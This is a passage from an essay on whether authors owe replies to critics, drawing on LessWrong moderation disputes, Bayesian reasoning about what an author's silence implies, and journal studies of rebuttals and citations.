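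How far the duty to reply extends is harder to say. *Arguers' Obligations* (2002) quotes a 1998 paper in which Johnson called the duty "unconditional" from the perspective of logic. Govier (1998) saw good reasons for his proposal but thought it unrealistic to expect arguers to answer every objection and address every alternative. Arguers have to choose which ones need and merit an answer. Johnson later wrote only that a paradigm case of an argument has a dialectical tier, the part that responds to objections and alternatives.

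Govier also objects that the duty leads to a regress. A reply to an objection is itself an argument, so it would need its own replies to objections, and so on without end. Scott F. Aikin defends Johnson against this and other criticisms by starting from what hearers need. In his view, an argument can justify a hearer in accepting its conclusion only if it deals with considerations that would otherwise defeat that justification. The objection about prompts in the invented probe example is one such consideration.

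Aikin, like Achmiz, bases the duty to reply on what readers need in order to know something. But if that is the basis, it doesn't matter much who answers, and a good third-party answer meets the need. An author with no time to answer can also meet it by claiming less, so that the objection no longer threatens the conclusion.

#### Answers that are worse than silence

In his 1987 essay *Logical rudeness*, the philosopher Peter Suber described responses that let a person avoid addressing a criticism. One type explains the critic's behaviour instead of answering the claim. For example, an author who believes that people doubt the dangers of AI because the subject frightens them might tell a doubter that he is frightened. According to LessWrong's *Logical Rudeness*, all the types evade "a responsibility to answer criticism on the merits", and the criticized theory provides the justification for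 doing so.

An author who doesn't reply because she is busy is not logically rude in Suber's sense, because her excuse doesn't come from her theory. According to LessWrong's summary, the essay also cautions that rudeness does not show a theory is false, and that refusing to address criticism because the opponent is rude is itself rude. According to the same summary, Yudkowsky later extended the term to other offences, such as defending a claim with one reason and then, after someone has gone to great trouble to disprove that reason, saying the claim really rests on another. This does more harm than not replying, since the critic has done the work and still has no answer.

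#### A weak norm

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the dispute was about how strong the norm of replying should be. Lizka, whose job was to engage with that forum, wrote in *You don't have to respond to every comment* (2022) that replying is often helpful but "should not be an obligation or even a strong norm". Authors may find a conversation draining, have better uses for their time, or just not want to reply. If they felt obliged to answer every comment, some would waste their energy and others would never post.

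A commenter named Owen agreed that a strong norm would be a mistake but wanted a weak one, under which authors try to respond to substantive comments unless it is inconvenient. Owen compared posting without responding to giving a talk without taking questions, which is sometimes the right choice but a loss to the audience. Short replies such as "good point" would count. Owen would even have preferred people to post half as much if they engaged properly with the comments they got.

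Another commenter replied that even this might do more harm than good. The philosopher William MacAskill had said that the comments made him uncomfortable posting on the forum, and had announced in his latest post that he would not respond to any. An author may also have to choose between answering comments and writing a second post.

Owen's position fits the philosophical arguments better than a universal duty to reply or no duty at all, because it covers objections that matter to the claim and allows for authors' limits. But it would be hard to apply evenly. Owen wanted everyone to feel a little obligation without being overwhelmed, and suspected that some authors already felt too much and others felt none. A general reminder to reply would probably put the most pressure on authors who already feel too much obligation.

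### What readers may infer

Readers can draw conclusions from an author's silence whether or not the author owed them a reply. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, argues that no norm can forbid this. An author might leave a question unanswered for many reasons, such as missing the notification, but one possible reason is being unable to answer it. How likely that is compared with the other reasons is a matter of fact, so a rule against treating silence as evidence would require people to believe something false.

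This is true, but norms still affect what silence means because they affect who stays silent. If nobody minds when an author ignores a comment, many authors with good answers won't bother to give them, and readers will learn little about the objection from the silence. Owen had also noticed that if the forum fully endorsed silence, readers would assume Owen was busy and had a good response, and a pointed question might never have the effect it deserved.

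The two sides in the 2020 argument disagreed less about what to infer from a missing answer than about whether authors have a duty to reply. The user clone of saturn took complete silence to mean only that the author was busy. A long exchange in which the author kept replying without ever answering the original question looked to this user like strong evidence. Asked about Achmiz's claim, the user preferred to say that readers should trust the post less, rather than that they should consider the author ignorant. Habryka agreed with that version, but guessed that they would disagree about how much less.

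#### Sabien on the price of silence

Duncan Sabien accepts in *Obligated to Respond*, an essay from September 2025, that authors never literally have to reply. He thinks it naive to conclude that ignoring a comment is free, and gives three examples of what it can cost:

- Some onlookers decide that an author who doesn't meet a challenge has no answer.
- A commenter mistakes the author's claim for a different one, the discussion follows the mistake, and later readers think the author made the second claim.
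- People behave badly in the comments, and readers assume that the author approves because he hasn't objected.

Sabien objects to critics who pressure an author to reply and then say the author could simply have ignored them. He wants these critics to admit that they are creating pressure, or to add a phrase that releases the author from replying. He doesn't ask them to stop, and he sometimes writes comments himself that he believes the other person should answer or lose credit.

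It seems fair to ask critics for this honesty, but they are more to blame for some of the three burdens than for others. If a sound objection makes readers doubt an unsupported claim, the author loses only credit the claim hadn't earned. If a commenter misreads a post, the author suffers for someone else's mistake. The third burden doesn't depend on whether an objection is right. Sabien's request also has a drawback. A commenter on the essay thought it neglected the advantages of a culture in which people say what they think without calculating the social effects, and saw that culture as a rare and possibly fragile achievement. A critic who has to work out how each objection will burden its target may decide not to post it.

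#### Goldberg on silence as acceptance

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg gives a more exact account of what people may assume from silence. When someone hears an assertion in a conversation and says nothing, competent speakers may assume by default that she accepts it, although other information can overturn the assumption (quoted in *Silence and Objecting*, 2018). Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence reconsidered*, explains that on Goldberg's view the silent person is usually not trying to communicate anything, but should still expect others to infer that she accepts what she heard.

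On a forum, the critique would be the assertion and the author would be the hearer, so her silence would suggest that she accepts the critique. But the principle fits forums badly. It applies to hearers who have observed the assertion, and outsiders often can't tell whether an author has seen a comment. It also applies to conversations, and a comment posted months after a post probably isn't part of one. The principle doesn't support Achmiz's inference about simple questions either, because a request for an example asserts nothing that the author could accept. Applied consistently, it would also imply that everyone who reads a post without replying accepts it.

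Other philosophers have questioned the principle in face-to-face settings too. *Silence and Objecting* traces some of the principle's most serious shortcomings to its disconnection from the actual world. In *Speech in non-ideal conditions*, Tanesini argues that such idealized accounts overlook differences in power, and that norms that let people presume acceptance can help silence speakers.

An author on LessWrong can ban a critic in the middle of a discussion, which is a simple example of unequal power. After Achmiz was banned this way, he noted on his own page that he could no longer reply in the discussion. Davis thought the note was reasonable, since readers might otherwise have taken Achmiz's silence as a sign that his position was weak.

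Habryka worried about the same inference. When Davis asked whether moderators would allow a separate post criticizing the ban, Habryka said such a post should mention the effort he had already put into the subject, because many readers would see a lack of response as some kind of admission that he was wrong. Davis complied and, as critics rarely do, wrote that readers should judge the arguments and not count it in Davis's favour if Habryka didn't reply.

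### What moderators should enforce

In 2020 Habryka said he wanted LessWrong's culture, not its moderators, to settle how people should phrase questions. By August 2025 he had concluded that this approach had failed with Achmiz. *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* argues that a commenter can burden authors merely by implying that they owe him an answer, even when most people on the site think they owe him none.

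Habryka thought that authors could not easily ignore Achmiz, because they and their readers saw in each of Achmiz's top-level comments an implied duty to respond. Moderators had denied that this duty existed, but most people would never read that discussion. Contesting the implication every time would mean collecting evidence about the subtext of a comment that looked like an innocent question, and enough users would upvote the question to make it seem that the author ought to answer. Habryka also believed that replying takes far more work than criticizing, so authors were worse off whether or not they replied.

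Habryka describes several earlier attempts to solve the problem. The moderators asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors had to reply, and he denied doing so. They encouraged authors to ban him from their posts. According to Habryka, Achmiz then said that authors who did this were acting in bad faith and deserved social punishment. The moderators limited how often he could comment for three months. Habryka writes that Achmiz behaved better for a few months before again calling for people to censure authors who used the moderation tools. The three-year ban followed.

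Davis disputed most of this in a reply of about 18,000 words, published in May 2026. Among other things, Davis argued that Habryka misrepresented Achmiz's view of obligation by quoting the first comment from 2020 without the later qualifications. Habryka had linked to the 2020 explanation in a footnote, but Davis thought that wasn't enough. The complaint is reasonable, because Achmiz's advice to downvote and ignore unproductive comments conflicts with Habryka's statement that Achmiz did not consider ignoring him a valid option. But it doesn't refute Habryka's main point, because authors might feel pressure from a comment even if its writer had said elsewhere that they could ignore it.

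It is hard to establish whether many authors felt that pressure. In June 2025, Habryka named several prominent authors whom he believed Achmiz had discouraged, and Davis checked this claim for two of them. The blogger Scott Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Jacob Falkovich wrote in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had turned positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka replied that he had discussed Achmiz with both men years earlier, and Alexander was willing to trust Habryka's memory of their conversation. Habryka also said he would have banned Achmiz even if no authors had complained.

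Davis did find public complaints from five authors. One of them, Sabien, had been in a long conflict with Achmiz and had withheld a post from LessWrong because of him. Two of the other four did not support banning Achmiz from the whole site. One opposed site-wide bans for people who make others uncomfortable, and the other thought it was a good solution for authors to ban Achmiz from their own posts. In the 2020 discussion, a different user said they occasionally ignored comments and had not noticed any significant social consequences. These accounts show that some authors found Achmiz's comments a burden, but not how much of that burden came from an implied duty to reply and how much from the criticism itself.

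#### Whether a narrower remedy would have worked

Davis argues that authors could already protect themselves by banning a commenter from their posts, as eight users had done to Achmiz. He thinks Achmiz's remarks elsewhere about those bans contributed reasonably to a discussion of how the site works. Habryka would answer that authors hesitate to ban someone if doing so brings public criticism. Newcomers, who may be the easiest to discourage, also lack the karma to ban anyone from their frontpage posts, though Davis suggests in a footnote that the site could drop or revise the karma limits.

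Achmiz had proposed letting users hide comments from people they wished to ignore. That would spare an author the unpleasantness of reading a comment, but everybody else would still see it without a reply and could still draw the inferences that worried Habryka and Sabien.

Davis also rejects the argument from unequal effort, because an honest author benefits if a question exposes a mistake, and readers can downvote bad questions. Davis adds that an unanswered question doesn't transfer status from the author to the critic, and that thorough answers often earn more karma than the questions. If so, authors have more reason to reply than Habryka allows. But the prospect of karma doesn't help an author who lacks the time to write a good answer.

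Vaniver, who sits on the board of the organisation behind LessWrong, replied to Davis that the two sides weighed the same things differently. He thought Davis and Achmiz gave no weight to some of the social downsides of criticism, while he and Habryka thought the site had to consider them. He believed a minimum standard of social graces helps an intellectual forum by keeping people contributing. He compared LessWrong with the Royal Society, the scientific society founded in the 17th century, whose members also took care to keep one another engaged. Davis thinks a forum for finding the truth should not limit relevant criticism to protect anyone's feelings.

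None of this required the moderators to decide whether authors owe replies. The sanction Achmiz proposes for authors who habitually ignore good criticism is that readers will rightly think less of them, which doesn't require a moderator. To justify a ban, moderators must instead show that a commenter does more harm than good and that milder measures have failed. Habryka documents years of milder measures, but the public evidence of harm consists largely of his and other moderators' accounts.

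Authors can also take on a duty themselves. *My experience with my debate policy* describes its writer's public policy on debating critics, which the writer says saves time and energy. Under Lizka's post, a commenter suggested that authors add a note saying they intend to read all comments but may not answer them. A critic who reads such a note knows what the author has promised before writing an objection.

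## How much doubt an author's silence should raise

When an author leaves an objection unanswered, whether readers should trust the claim less depends on how likely the author was to stay silent if the objection is sound, compared with if it isn't. An objection is sound if the critic is right and the claim is weaker as a result.

### From silence to a probability

Suppose an author receives 200 substantive critiques, 100 sound and 100 unsound. She leaves 50 of the sound ones unanswered but only 20 of the unsound ones, because unsound critiques are easier to rebut. Of the 70 unanswered critiques, 50 are sound, so a reader who knows only that a particular critique went unanswered should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to about 71%.

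You can do the same calculation for any numbers with Bayes' rule. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4.

new odds = old odds × (probability of silence if the critique is sound ÷ probability of silence if it is unsound)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of silence, here 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. Dividing the new odds by the new odds plus one gives the probability that the critique is sound, which is 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%. Silence raises this probability if the ratio is above 1, lowers it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

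*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) uses two examples to explain why silence matters only sometimes. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Nobody would have evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so the lack of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. But if someone accuses their partner of an affair and the partner says nothing, the ratio is above 1, because a faithful partner would probably have denied it.

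Logicians call "She never refuted this, so it must be right" an argument from ignorance, and textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, describe the textbook examples as "not unsound but simply weak". The argument's strength depends on how much more likely the author would be to stay silent if the critique were right than if it were wrong.

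The table gives three cases. The probabilities of silence are assumptions, and each case starts from even odds that the critique is sound.

| Author | Silent if the critique is sound | Silent if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is sound, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never replies to anyone | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 51% |
| Is active in the thread but skips this objection | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 71% |
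| Is known to ignore only weak comments | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 33% |

The first author's silence provides almost no evidence because she would probably have been silent anyway. The second author was answering people in the discussion, so her silence is more surprising if she had a good answer. The third author's silence is evidence against the critique. The 0.4 allows for sound critiques that she misses or mistakes for weak ones.

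The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If a reader thinks, after reading the objection in the second case, that it is 20% likely to be sound, the silence raises that to 38%. If the reader starts at 80%, the silence raises it to 91%.

These are probabilities that the critique is sound, and an author's silence usually has a smaller effect on the probability of the original claim. In the invented post about a probe that detects a language model's lies, a commenter objected that the probe might have learned to spot the instruction to lie. Suppose a reader gives the post's conclusion an 80% chance of being true if the objection is wrong and 40% if it is right. If the objection has a 50% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 60% chance of being true. That falls to 51% if the author is active in the thread but skips the objection, rises to 67% if she is known to ignore only weak comments,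 and stays at 60% if she almost never replies.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody can calculate the ratio for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, because there is no systematic count of author replies there. The nearest evidence comes from journals, and most of it suggests a ratio not far from 1.

#### Severe criticism at the BMJ

Unanswered criticisms in the BMJ cohort were, on average, as severe as answered ones. They should have been more severe if authors tended to avoid the most damaging objections. In *Adequacy of authors' replies to criticism raised in electronic letters*, Gøtzsche, Delamothe and colleagues (2010) concluded that authors are reluctant to respond to criticism in general, but no less likely to respond when it is severe.

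This is a good reason not to assume that silence means the author is stuck. But it falls well short of showing that the ratio is 1, because two editors judged how serious each problem was, and a serious criticism can be wrong. The two averages could have matched even if authors had answered every mistaken criticism and ignored every correct one. The study also covers only one journal in one field, and the 105 papers that drew substantive criticism are too few to rule out a modest difference.

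Medical authors are also under more pressure to reply than forum authors. BMJ's guidance page *Rapid responses* tells authors they have "an academic duty to respond to substantive criticism". If silence should raise little doubt where authors have been told to reply, it should probably raise even less on a forum that lets them choose whether to reply. But that is a guess, since forum authors may find it easier to reply, which would make a missing reply more surprising.

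#### Requests for data

Two psychology studies come closer to measuring a likelihood ratio, although they are about authors who didn't share their data when asked. Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, looked at 49 papers whose authors had been asked for their data. They recalculated the papers' statistics from the published figures and found seven papers in which a result reported as statistically significant was not significant when recalculated.

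Authors had not shared their data for any of the seven papers, or for 21 of the other 42. The likelihood ratio of not sharing is therefore 7/7 divided by 21/42, or 2. A reader who learned only that an author hadn't shared data should have raised their estimate of the chance of such an error from 14% to 25%.

Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, repeated the comparison on 286 papers.

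| | Papers with an error affecting significance | Those whose authors did not share | Other papers | Those whose authors did not share | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 7 | 7 (100%) | 42 | 21 (50%) | 2.0 |
| Replication | 21 | 14 (67%) | 265 | 164 (62%) | 1.08 |

In the larger sample, not sharing raises the chance of an error from 7.3% to 7.9%, which hardly matters. The counts are still small, so a 95% interval for the second ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.5. Claesen and colleagues tried 36 versions of the test on their data and found no significant relationship in any of them. They caution that the two samples came from different years and journals, and that they found errors with software, while the first team worked by hand.

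Not sharing data also differs somewhat from silence. In the first study, 13 of the 28 authors who didn't share never answered the request or its two reminders. Another 12 promised the data but still hadn't sent it six years later, and three refused because they had lost it or lacked the time. An error in published statistics may also be only a typing mistake. Still, the evidence gives little support for assigning a high ratio to silence, since seven striking cases suggested a ratio of 2 and a larger sample suggested almost no effect.

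#### Half of a ratio

*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, a review of withdrawn papers on AI, reports that 44.8% of authors did not respond to the retraction and 35.4% disputed it. To judge how much doubt silence should raise, we also need the share of authors who stay silent when the accusation against them is wrong, which can't be estimated from a sample of only retracted papers. If that share were also about 45%, silence would not indicate whether an accusation was right. The review mentions disengagement and difficulty in contacting authors as possible reasons for the silence.

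### What moves the ratio

Young and colleagues theorize that silence can be informative because people often stay silent when what they want others to believe conflicts with the need to be accurate. An author who wants to defend her claim but can't honestly say the objection is wrong may say nothing. Her silence is informative only if she knows whether the objection is wrong, since an author who has no idea will also say nothing.

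In the model's clearest case, the author is strongly motivated to reject the objection but would face serious consequences for saying something false. She rejects it if she believes it is wrong and otherwise stays silent. If there is an 80% chance that she knows whether the objection is sound, she is certain to be silent when it is sound and 20% likely to be silent when it isn't, so silence is 5 times as likely when the objection is sound. If there is only a 20% chance that she knows, silence is 1.25 times as likely.

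People seem to reason roughly like this. In an experiment, 325 people read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about the effects of a tax reform. They took the silence as a bad sign for the government's policy. They did so more strongly when the politician was the finance minister than when he was a junior member, and more strongly when he was in a parliament where lying was illegal than when he was on the street. The model, using another group's starting assumptions, accounted for 98% of the variation among the eight average answers.

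But the politicians had clearly heard the question, and the model doesn't account for people who are silent because they are busy. Forum authors have many such reasons for silence, including lack of time and having left the site. These make silence more likely whether or not the critique is sound, which pushes the ratio towards 1. The experiment also tested only how people draw conclusions from silence, not whether they would be right to do so on a forum.

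The effect of one such reason is easy to calculate. Let s be the chance that the author saw the critique, and let a and b be her chances of staying silent after seeing it, if it is sound and if it is unsound. An author who never saw it is certain to be silent. If soundness doesn't affect whether she saw it, the ratio is

(1 − s + sa) ÷ (1 − s + sb)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, as for the active author, the ratio is 2.5 if she definitely saw the critique, which raises even odds to 71%. If there is only a 50% chance that she saw it, the ratio is 1.25 and even odds rise to 56%. If the chance is 20%, they rise to only 52%.

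A reader can therefore learn a lot about the ratio from the surrounding thread and the author's comment page. The following questions are worth asking before drawing conclusions from silence.

| Question | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
| Did the author see the critique? | Evidence that she did, such as a thank-you or a mention elsewhere, moves the ratio away from 1. Without such evidence it stays closer to 1. |
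| Was she active at the time? | Comments elsewhere on the site that week make it more likely that she saw the critique and had time for it. |
| Did she answer weaker comments nearby? | This raises the ratio, because she was clearly reading and replying. |
| Did she answer somebody else who raised the same point? | The ratio is close to 1. She may have seen no need to repeat herself, and the reader should look at that answer. |
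| Had she left? | The ratio is close to 1, since she would have been silent either way. |
| Could she answer without new work? | If so, the ratio is higher. A question about how she collected her data needs only a sentence, but a request for another experiment may go unanswered for months. |
| Has she said which comments she ignores? | If she skips comments she finds weak, and judges them well, the ratio can fall below 1. |

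Weak comments are often quicker to answer, so an author with ten spare minutes may answer three of them and never get to the difficult objection, whether or not it is sound. Her silence should raise more doubt if she wrote long replies to the weak comments.

An author's own statements can greatly change how much doubt his silence should raise, as they did with Pope's objections to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had seen the post and was active in the thread, which would normally raise the ratio. But he had also said that he might judge the post by a sample, and he then answered the point Pope offered. An author who does this will leave most of the other objections unanswered whatever their merits, so Yudkowsky's silence on any one of the remaining 12 has a ratio near 1. Pope's revised objection about self-improvement is a little different because it continued an exchange that Yudkowsky had joined.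 Even there, Yudkowsky's closing remark gave readers some reason to expect no further reply.

#### Counting the same silence twice

The questions in the checklist overlap, so a reader can't work out a separate ratio for each and multiply them. For example, whether the author was active at the time matters largely because an active author is more likely to have seen the critique. If she thanked the commenter, the reader already knows she saw it, and learning that she was online that day adds little.

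The same mistake is possible with several critics. Suppose five people raise the objection about prompts and the author answers none of them. Multiplying five ratios of 2.5 together gives almost 98, which would turn even odds into a probability of 99%. But if she was travelling, or had decided not to discuss the post, that one fact explains all five silences, so together they should count as little more than one. She is less likely to have missed an objection that five people raised, which is a reason to raise the ratio slightly.

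### Why a reply is weak evidence too

If silence makes a critique more likely to be sound, a reply has to make it less likely. The active author replies to half of sound critiques and 80% of unsound ones, so on learning that she has replied, a reader should lower the chance that the critique is sound from 50% to 38%, even before reading the reply. Both outcomes can't count against the author, so a reader can't consistently treat silence as an admission and any reply as defensiveness.

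A reply can also be evidence that a critique is sound. The author who ignores only comments she considers weak replies to 60% of sound critiques and 20% of unsound ones. Her reply raises the chance that a critique is sound from 50% to 75%, because she seems to have thought it worth her time.

All of this concerns only whether somebody replied. The reply's content should matter far more, if it addresses the objection. The best evidence on how often replies fail to do so comes from *COMPare*, the study of letters about 58 misreported clinical trials. Before a trial begins, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, so that they can't later choose the most flattering ones. The reports of these trials had dropped registered outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

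The journals published 23 of the letters, and 20 of the research teams replied. If the letters were right, as the *COMPare* team believed, authors answered 87% of sound criticisms in this setting. Even if they would have answered every unsound letter too, the ratio for a reply would be 0.87, and learning only that the researchers had replied should have lowered a reader's estimate of the chance that the letter was right from 50% to about 47%.

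Nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements, in the *COMPare* team's judgement. The team sorted the ways researchers responded to criticism into five groups:

- **Diversion.** One team wrote that 13 authors and 44 collaborators had spent almost a decade on the trial. Another defended recruiting more patients than planned, which the letter had not mentioned.
- **Challenging the discussion itself.** Some preferred ordinary peer review to open criticism after publication, or regretted the focus on "the negative aspects of published studies".
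- **Asking for trust.** Researchers said that they had no wish to manipulate the findings, or that the missing outcomes wouldn't change the main result.
- **Incorrect statements about their own paper.** One team said its paper made clear that pneumonia diagnosed by a physician was not a primary outcome. The paper called it the "co-primary outcome".
- **Technical arguments.** One team blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three main outcomes, although the paper had found room for 16 additional ones that nobody had registered.

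Some of these statements may be true. A useful test is to assume that everything in a reply is true and ask whether the objection still stands. The trial probably did take almost a decade, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the paper would still have left out registered outcomes. The test is harder to apply to the statement about pneumonia, which would have answered the letter if it had been accurate, so a reader has to check it against the paper.

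The *COMPare* team did not claim to know why researchers wrote such things. Some may not have understood the reporting rules, and others may have understood them and tried to deflect the criticism. Still others may have had little wish to learn the rules and expected only one round of public criticism. That expectation would have been reasonable, since the journals printed only two of the team's follow-up letters. The reporting rules also leave less room for dispute than most questions on an alignment forum, so the rate of failed answers may be different there.

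Concessions are more informative than denials. Eight of the research teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, though all but two added caveats or further problematic statements, and only one of the 58 trials received a correction. Authors have little reason to concede a point they could rebut. If they concede 40% of sound critiques and 2% of unsound ones (these figures are also assumed), a concession has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability that a critique is sound from 50% to 95%. A statement that a paper's conclusions still stand is, on its own, weak evidence that they do, because nearly all the replies that Hardwicke and colleagues collected included one.

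### Judging the critique itself

A reader will usually learn more from checking the critique against the post than from the author's silence. Suppose she correctly identifies 80% of sound critiques and 80% of unsound ones. If she starts at even odds and judges a critique sound, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the probability that it is sound rises to 80%. With 70% accuracy, the ratio is 2.3, which is almost as strong as the evidence from an active author's silence and much stronger than the evidence from the silence of an author who rarely replies.

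Checking the critique itself is often less work, too. A reader has to search six kinds of place to establish that an author hasn't answered, and also look into her habits to estimate the ratio. Checking whether every lie in the probe's training data came from an instruction may take five minutes with the post's description of its methods.

Readers can assess many critiques without specialist resources. Of the 58 critiques that Hardwicke and colleagues examined, 45 raised questions of interpretation and only seven included new data or analyses. A careful reader can often judge whether a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, whether or not the author has replied.

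Some critiques are too hard for most readers to check, however. An objection may depend on mathematics that few people can follow or an experiment that costs too much to repeat, or it may be too long for a reader with half an hour to spare. In these cases, an answer from a competent third party is better evidence than the author's silence. Without one, the reader may have to leave the starting odds almost unchanged.

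An author's silence is most informative when only the author knows the answer. For example, a commenter might ask whether the probe's author chose the network layer after seeing the test results. If the post doesn't include this and the code isn't public, readers can't find out for themselves, but the author could answer in a sentence. If she has seen the question and kept replying to others for a week without answering it, readers have good reason to trust the 95% figure less.

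## What silence does to the standing of claim and critique

Few readers will work out how strongly an author's silence counts as evidence. Most skim the thread, vote, or come across the claim in another post that links to it. Their reactions determine the claim's standing, which may differ from how well supported it is. Some people who see an unanswered objection assume the author has no answer, and the claim loses standing. Others never see the objection because later authors cite the post without mentioning its comments, so the claim keeps its standing among them, however good the objection was.

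### Readers who take silence for defeat

In *Obligated to Respond*, Sabien guesses that if a hundred people glance at an exchange the author has left unanswered, "ten or twenty or thirty" of them will read some meaning into the silence. Some of these may only think the author rude, not defeated. Sabien also thinks many onlookers won't check whether the challenge was fair, so a bad objection may hurt the author's standing as much as a good one.

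Even so, the claim's average standing might not change much. Suppose 100 readers each give a claim a 60% chance of being true, and 20 of them lower that to 40% because the author hasn't replied. The average falls to 56%. In the previous section's example, silence should have lowered the same 60% to 51% if the author was active in the thread, and left it unchanged if she almost never replied to anyone. The drop to 56% is therefore too small for the active author and too large for the other, and most readers wouldn't know which kind of author had made the claim.

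Votes may shift too. During an argument about authors' power to ban commenters, one LessWrong user said that a post sometimes collects many upvotes until somebody writes a good critique, and then its karma plummets. The user gave no examples and didn't mention whether the authors had replied. The critiques may have persuaded people, who might have changed their votes even if the authors had replied. Outsiders also couldn't easily check the claim, because LessWrong at the time showed a post's total karma and number of votes but not how many were downvotes. The site's team had briefly tried showing downvote counts and found that this made the site more stressful, since a single downvote felt like a sign that something was wrong.

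The same user treated a lack of criticism as useful evidence in a post's favour. That is risky with difficult posts, because it may only mean that nobody has spent enough time looking for flaws. The user said that finding a flaw in a new cryptographic idea can take hundreds of hours, and that some flaws in their own work on decision theory had taken months or years to surface.

The strongest evidence for this first effect is the previous section's experiment, which used dialogues where politicians ignored a question. The dialogues showed people the silence directly, but a forum reader may never scroll far enough to see it. An author's behaviour did weaken a claim's standing with the donor who lowered his estimate of the probability of doom after reading Yudkowsky's first comment to Pope, but he was reacting to what Yudkowsky wrote rather than to silence.

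### Later authors who cite only the post

A post's claims spread through links, quotations and summaries, but the comments stay under the post. An author who links to it doesn't have to describe the comments, and a reader who doesn't follow the link may never learn that anyone objected.

#### The "now-debunked" analogy

One example concerns the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. An argument for expecting this is that human abilities grew enormously in what was, for evolution, a very short time. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but this learning is lost when they die, and natural selection only slightly changes the traits of the next generation.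 Culture let humans pass on part of what they had learned, and Pope thinks this explains the jump.

Five months later, Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued against a moratorium on AI development. Belrose wrote that early theoretical work on alignment may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, and gave "the now-debunked analogy from evolution" as the first example, with a link to Pope's post. Belrose later cited the same post for "a debunking of that analogy".

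RobertM, a LessWrong developer and administrator, objected that Pope's post had met "substantial pushback in the comments". He thought the pushback was more right than wrong and that the post misunderstood the position it argued against. He also looked at the paragraph's other four citations and concluded that none supported Belrose's claims. One was a post by Rohin Shah on whether certain theorems about rational choice imply that a superintelligent AI will pursue goals. A year after writing it, Shah commented that he thought people were likely to build AI systems with goals, and that he denied only that the theorems showed this. Anyone who read Belrose's essay without following the link would have missed this qualification.

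The comments under Pope's post contain serious objections. One commenter argued that a single training run could plausibly produce important new abilities, for instance through a better algorithm. The commenter suspected Pope of attacking a straw man when he wrote that he didn't expect any developer to suddenly get between 100,000 and a billion times more computing power than all previous ones. Pope replied to some of the criticism, and at least one commenter edited a comment after he responded. The word "debunked" leaves out both the objections and his replies.

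Belrose and Pope still hold a defensible position. In another discussion, Pope wrote that "evolution analogies are bad" because machine learning differs from evolution in many specific ways. Even RobertM rejected one argument from evolution in the discussion of Belrose's essay. He thought the goals animals evolved should not reassure anyone about AI, because those goals depended on pressures and circumstances that won't apply to AI training. People can reject one analogy with evolution and accept another, so it isn't clear which one "the analogy from evolution" refers to.

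RobertM's objection therefore shows that the matter was less settled than Belrose's wording suggests, but not that Pope was wrong. It would have been more accurate to write, "Pope disputes the analogy, and several commenters dispute his argument."

Some readers resist this kind of citation. In the same paragraph, Belrose also called the distinction between "inner" and "outer" alignment false and linked to another post. Roughly, outer alignment means training an AI towards the right goal, and inner alignment concerns whether the AI adopts that goal. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Rafael Harth wrote that he was not ready to abandon the distinction "just because there was one post criticizing it".

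Pope's post later won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The prize presumably raised the post's standing, but it also attracted criticism. It prompted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to write *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. It also prompted a response from another critic, who thought part of the post misled readers about evolutionary history and pointed out that animals pass on information and resources in many ways besides genes, including teaching, hormones and beaver dams. A commenter on Mowshowitz's response then defended one of Pope's examples. An author who wanted to cite Pope's post fairly after the contest would have had much more to read.

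### What citation studies show

One case can't show how often citing authors overlook criticism. The best measurements come from journals, because databases record who cites a paper and who cites criticism of it.

#### Citations after a rebuttal

Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011), in *Do rebuttals affect future science?*, studied seven prominent fisheries papers and their 24 rebuttals. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), other papers had cited the seven originals 2,982 times and the rebuttals 323 times. On average, an original got 17 times as many citations a year as a rebuttal.

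The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) reports that citations of the original papers did not fall after the rebuttals appeared, and that only 5% of the citations were critical. Papers that cited a rebuttal were generally neutral about the original, while papers that cited only the original accepted it uncritically. About 8% of the papers that cited a rebuttal presented it as supporting the original.

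These figures come from a small sample in one field. Hilborn was also not a neutral observer, since he had written three rebuttals to a famous projection that the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048.

*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* is a much larger study of more than 3,000 critical letters, with a comparison group. For each criticized paper, the researchers looked for an uncriticized one in the same journal and field, published at about the same time and with almost the same number of citations when the letter appeared. Over the next three years, citations grew at similar rates in both groups in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review Letters*. In a set of more specialised physics journals, the criticized papers did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

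The researchers think most citing authors never saw the letters. Only around 10% of papers that cited a criticized article from the general journals also cited the letter criticizing it, and around 15% did for the physics journals. The share fell over time. Papers that cited both tended to be closer in subject to the criticized article, so specialists were probably more likely to know about the criticism.

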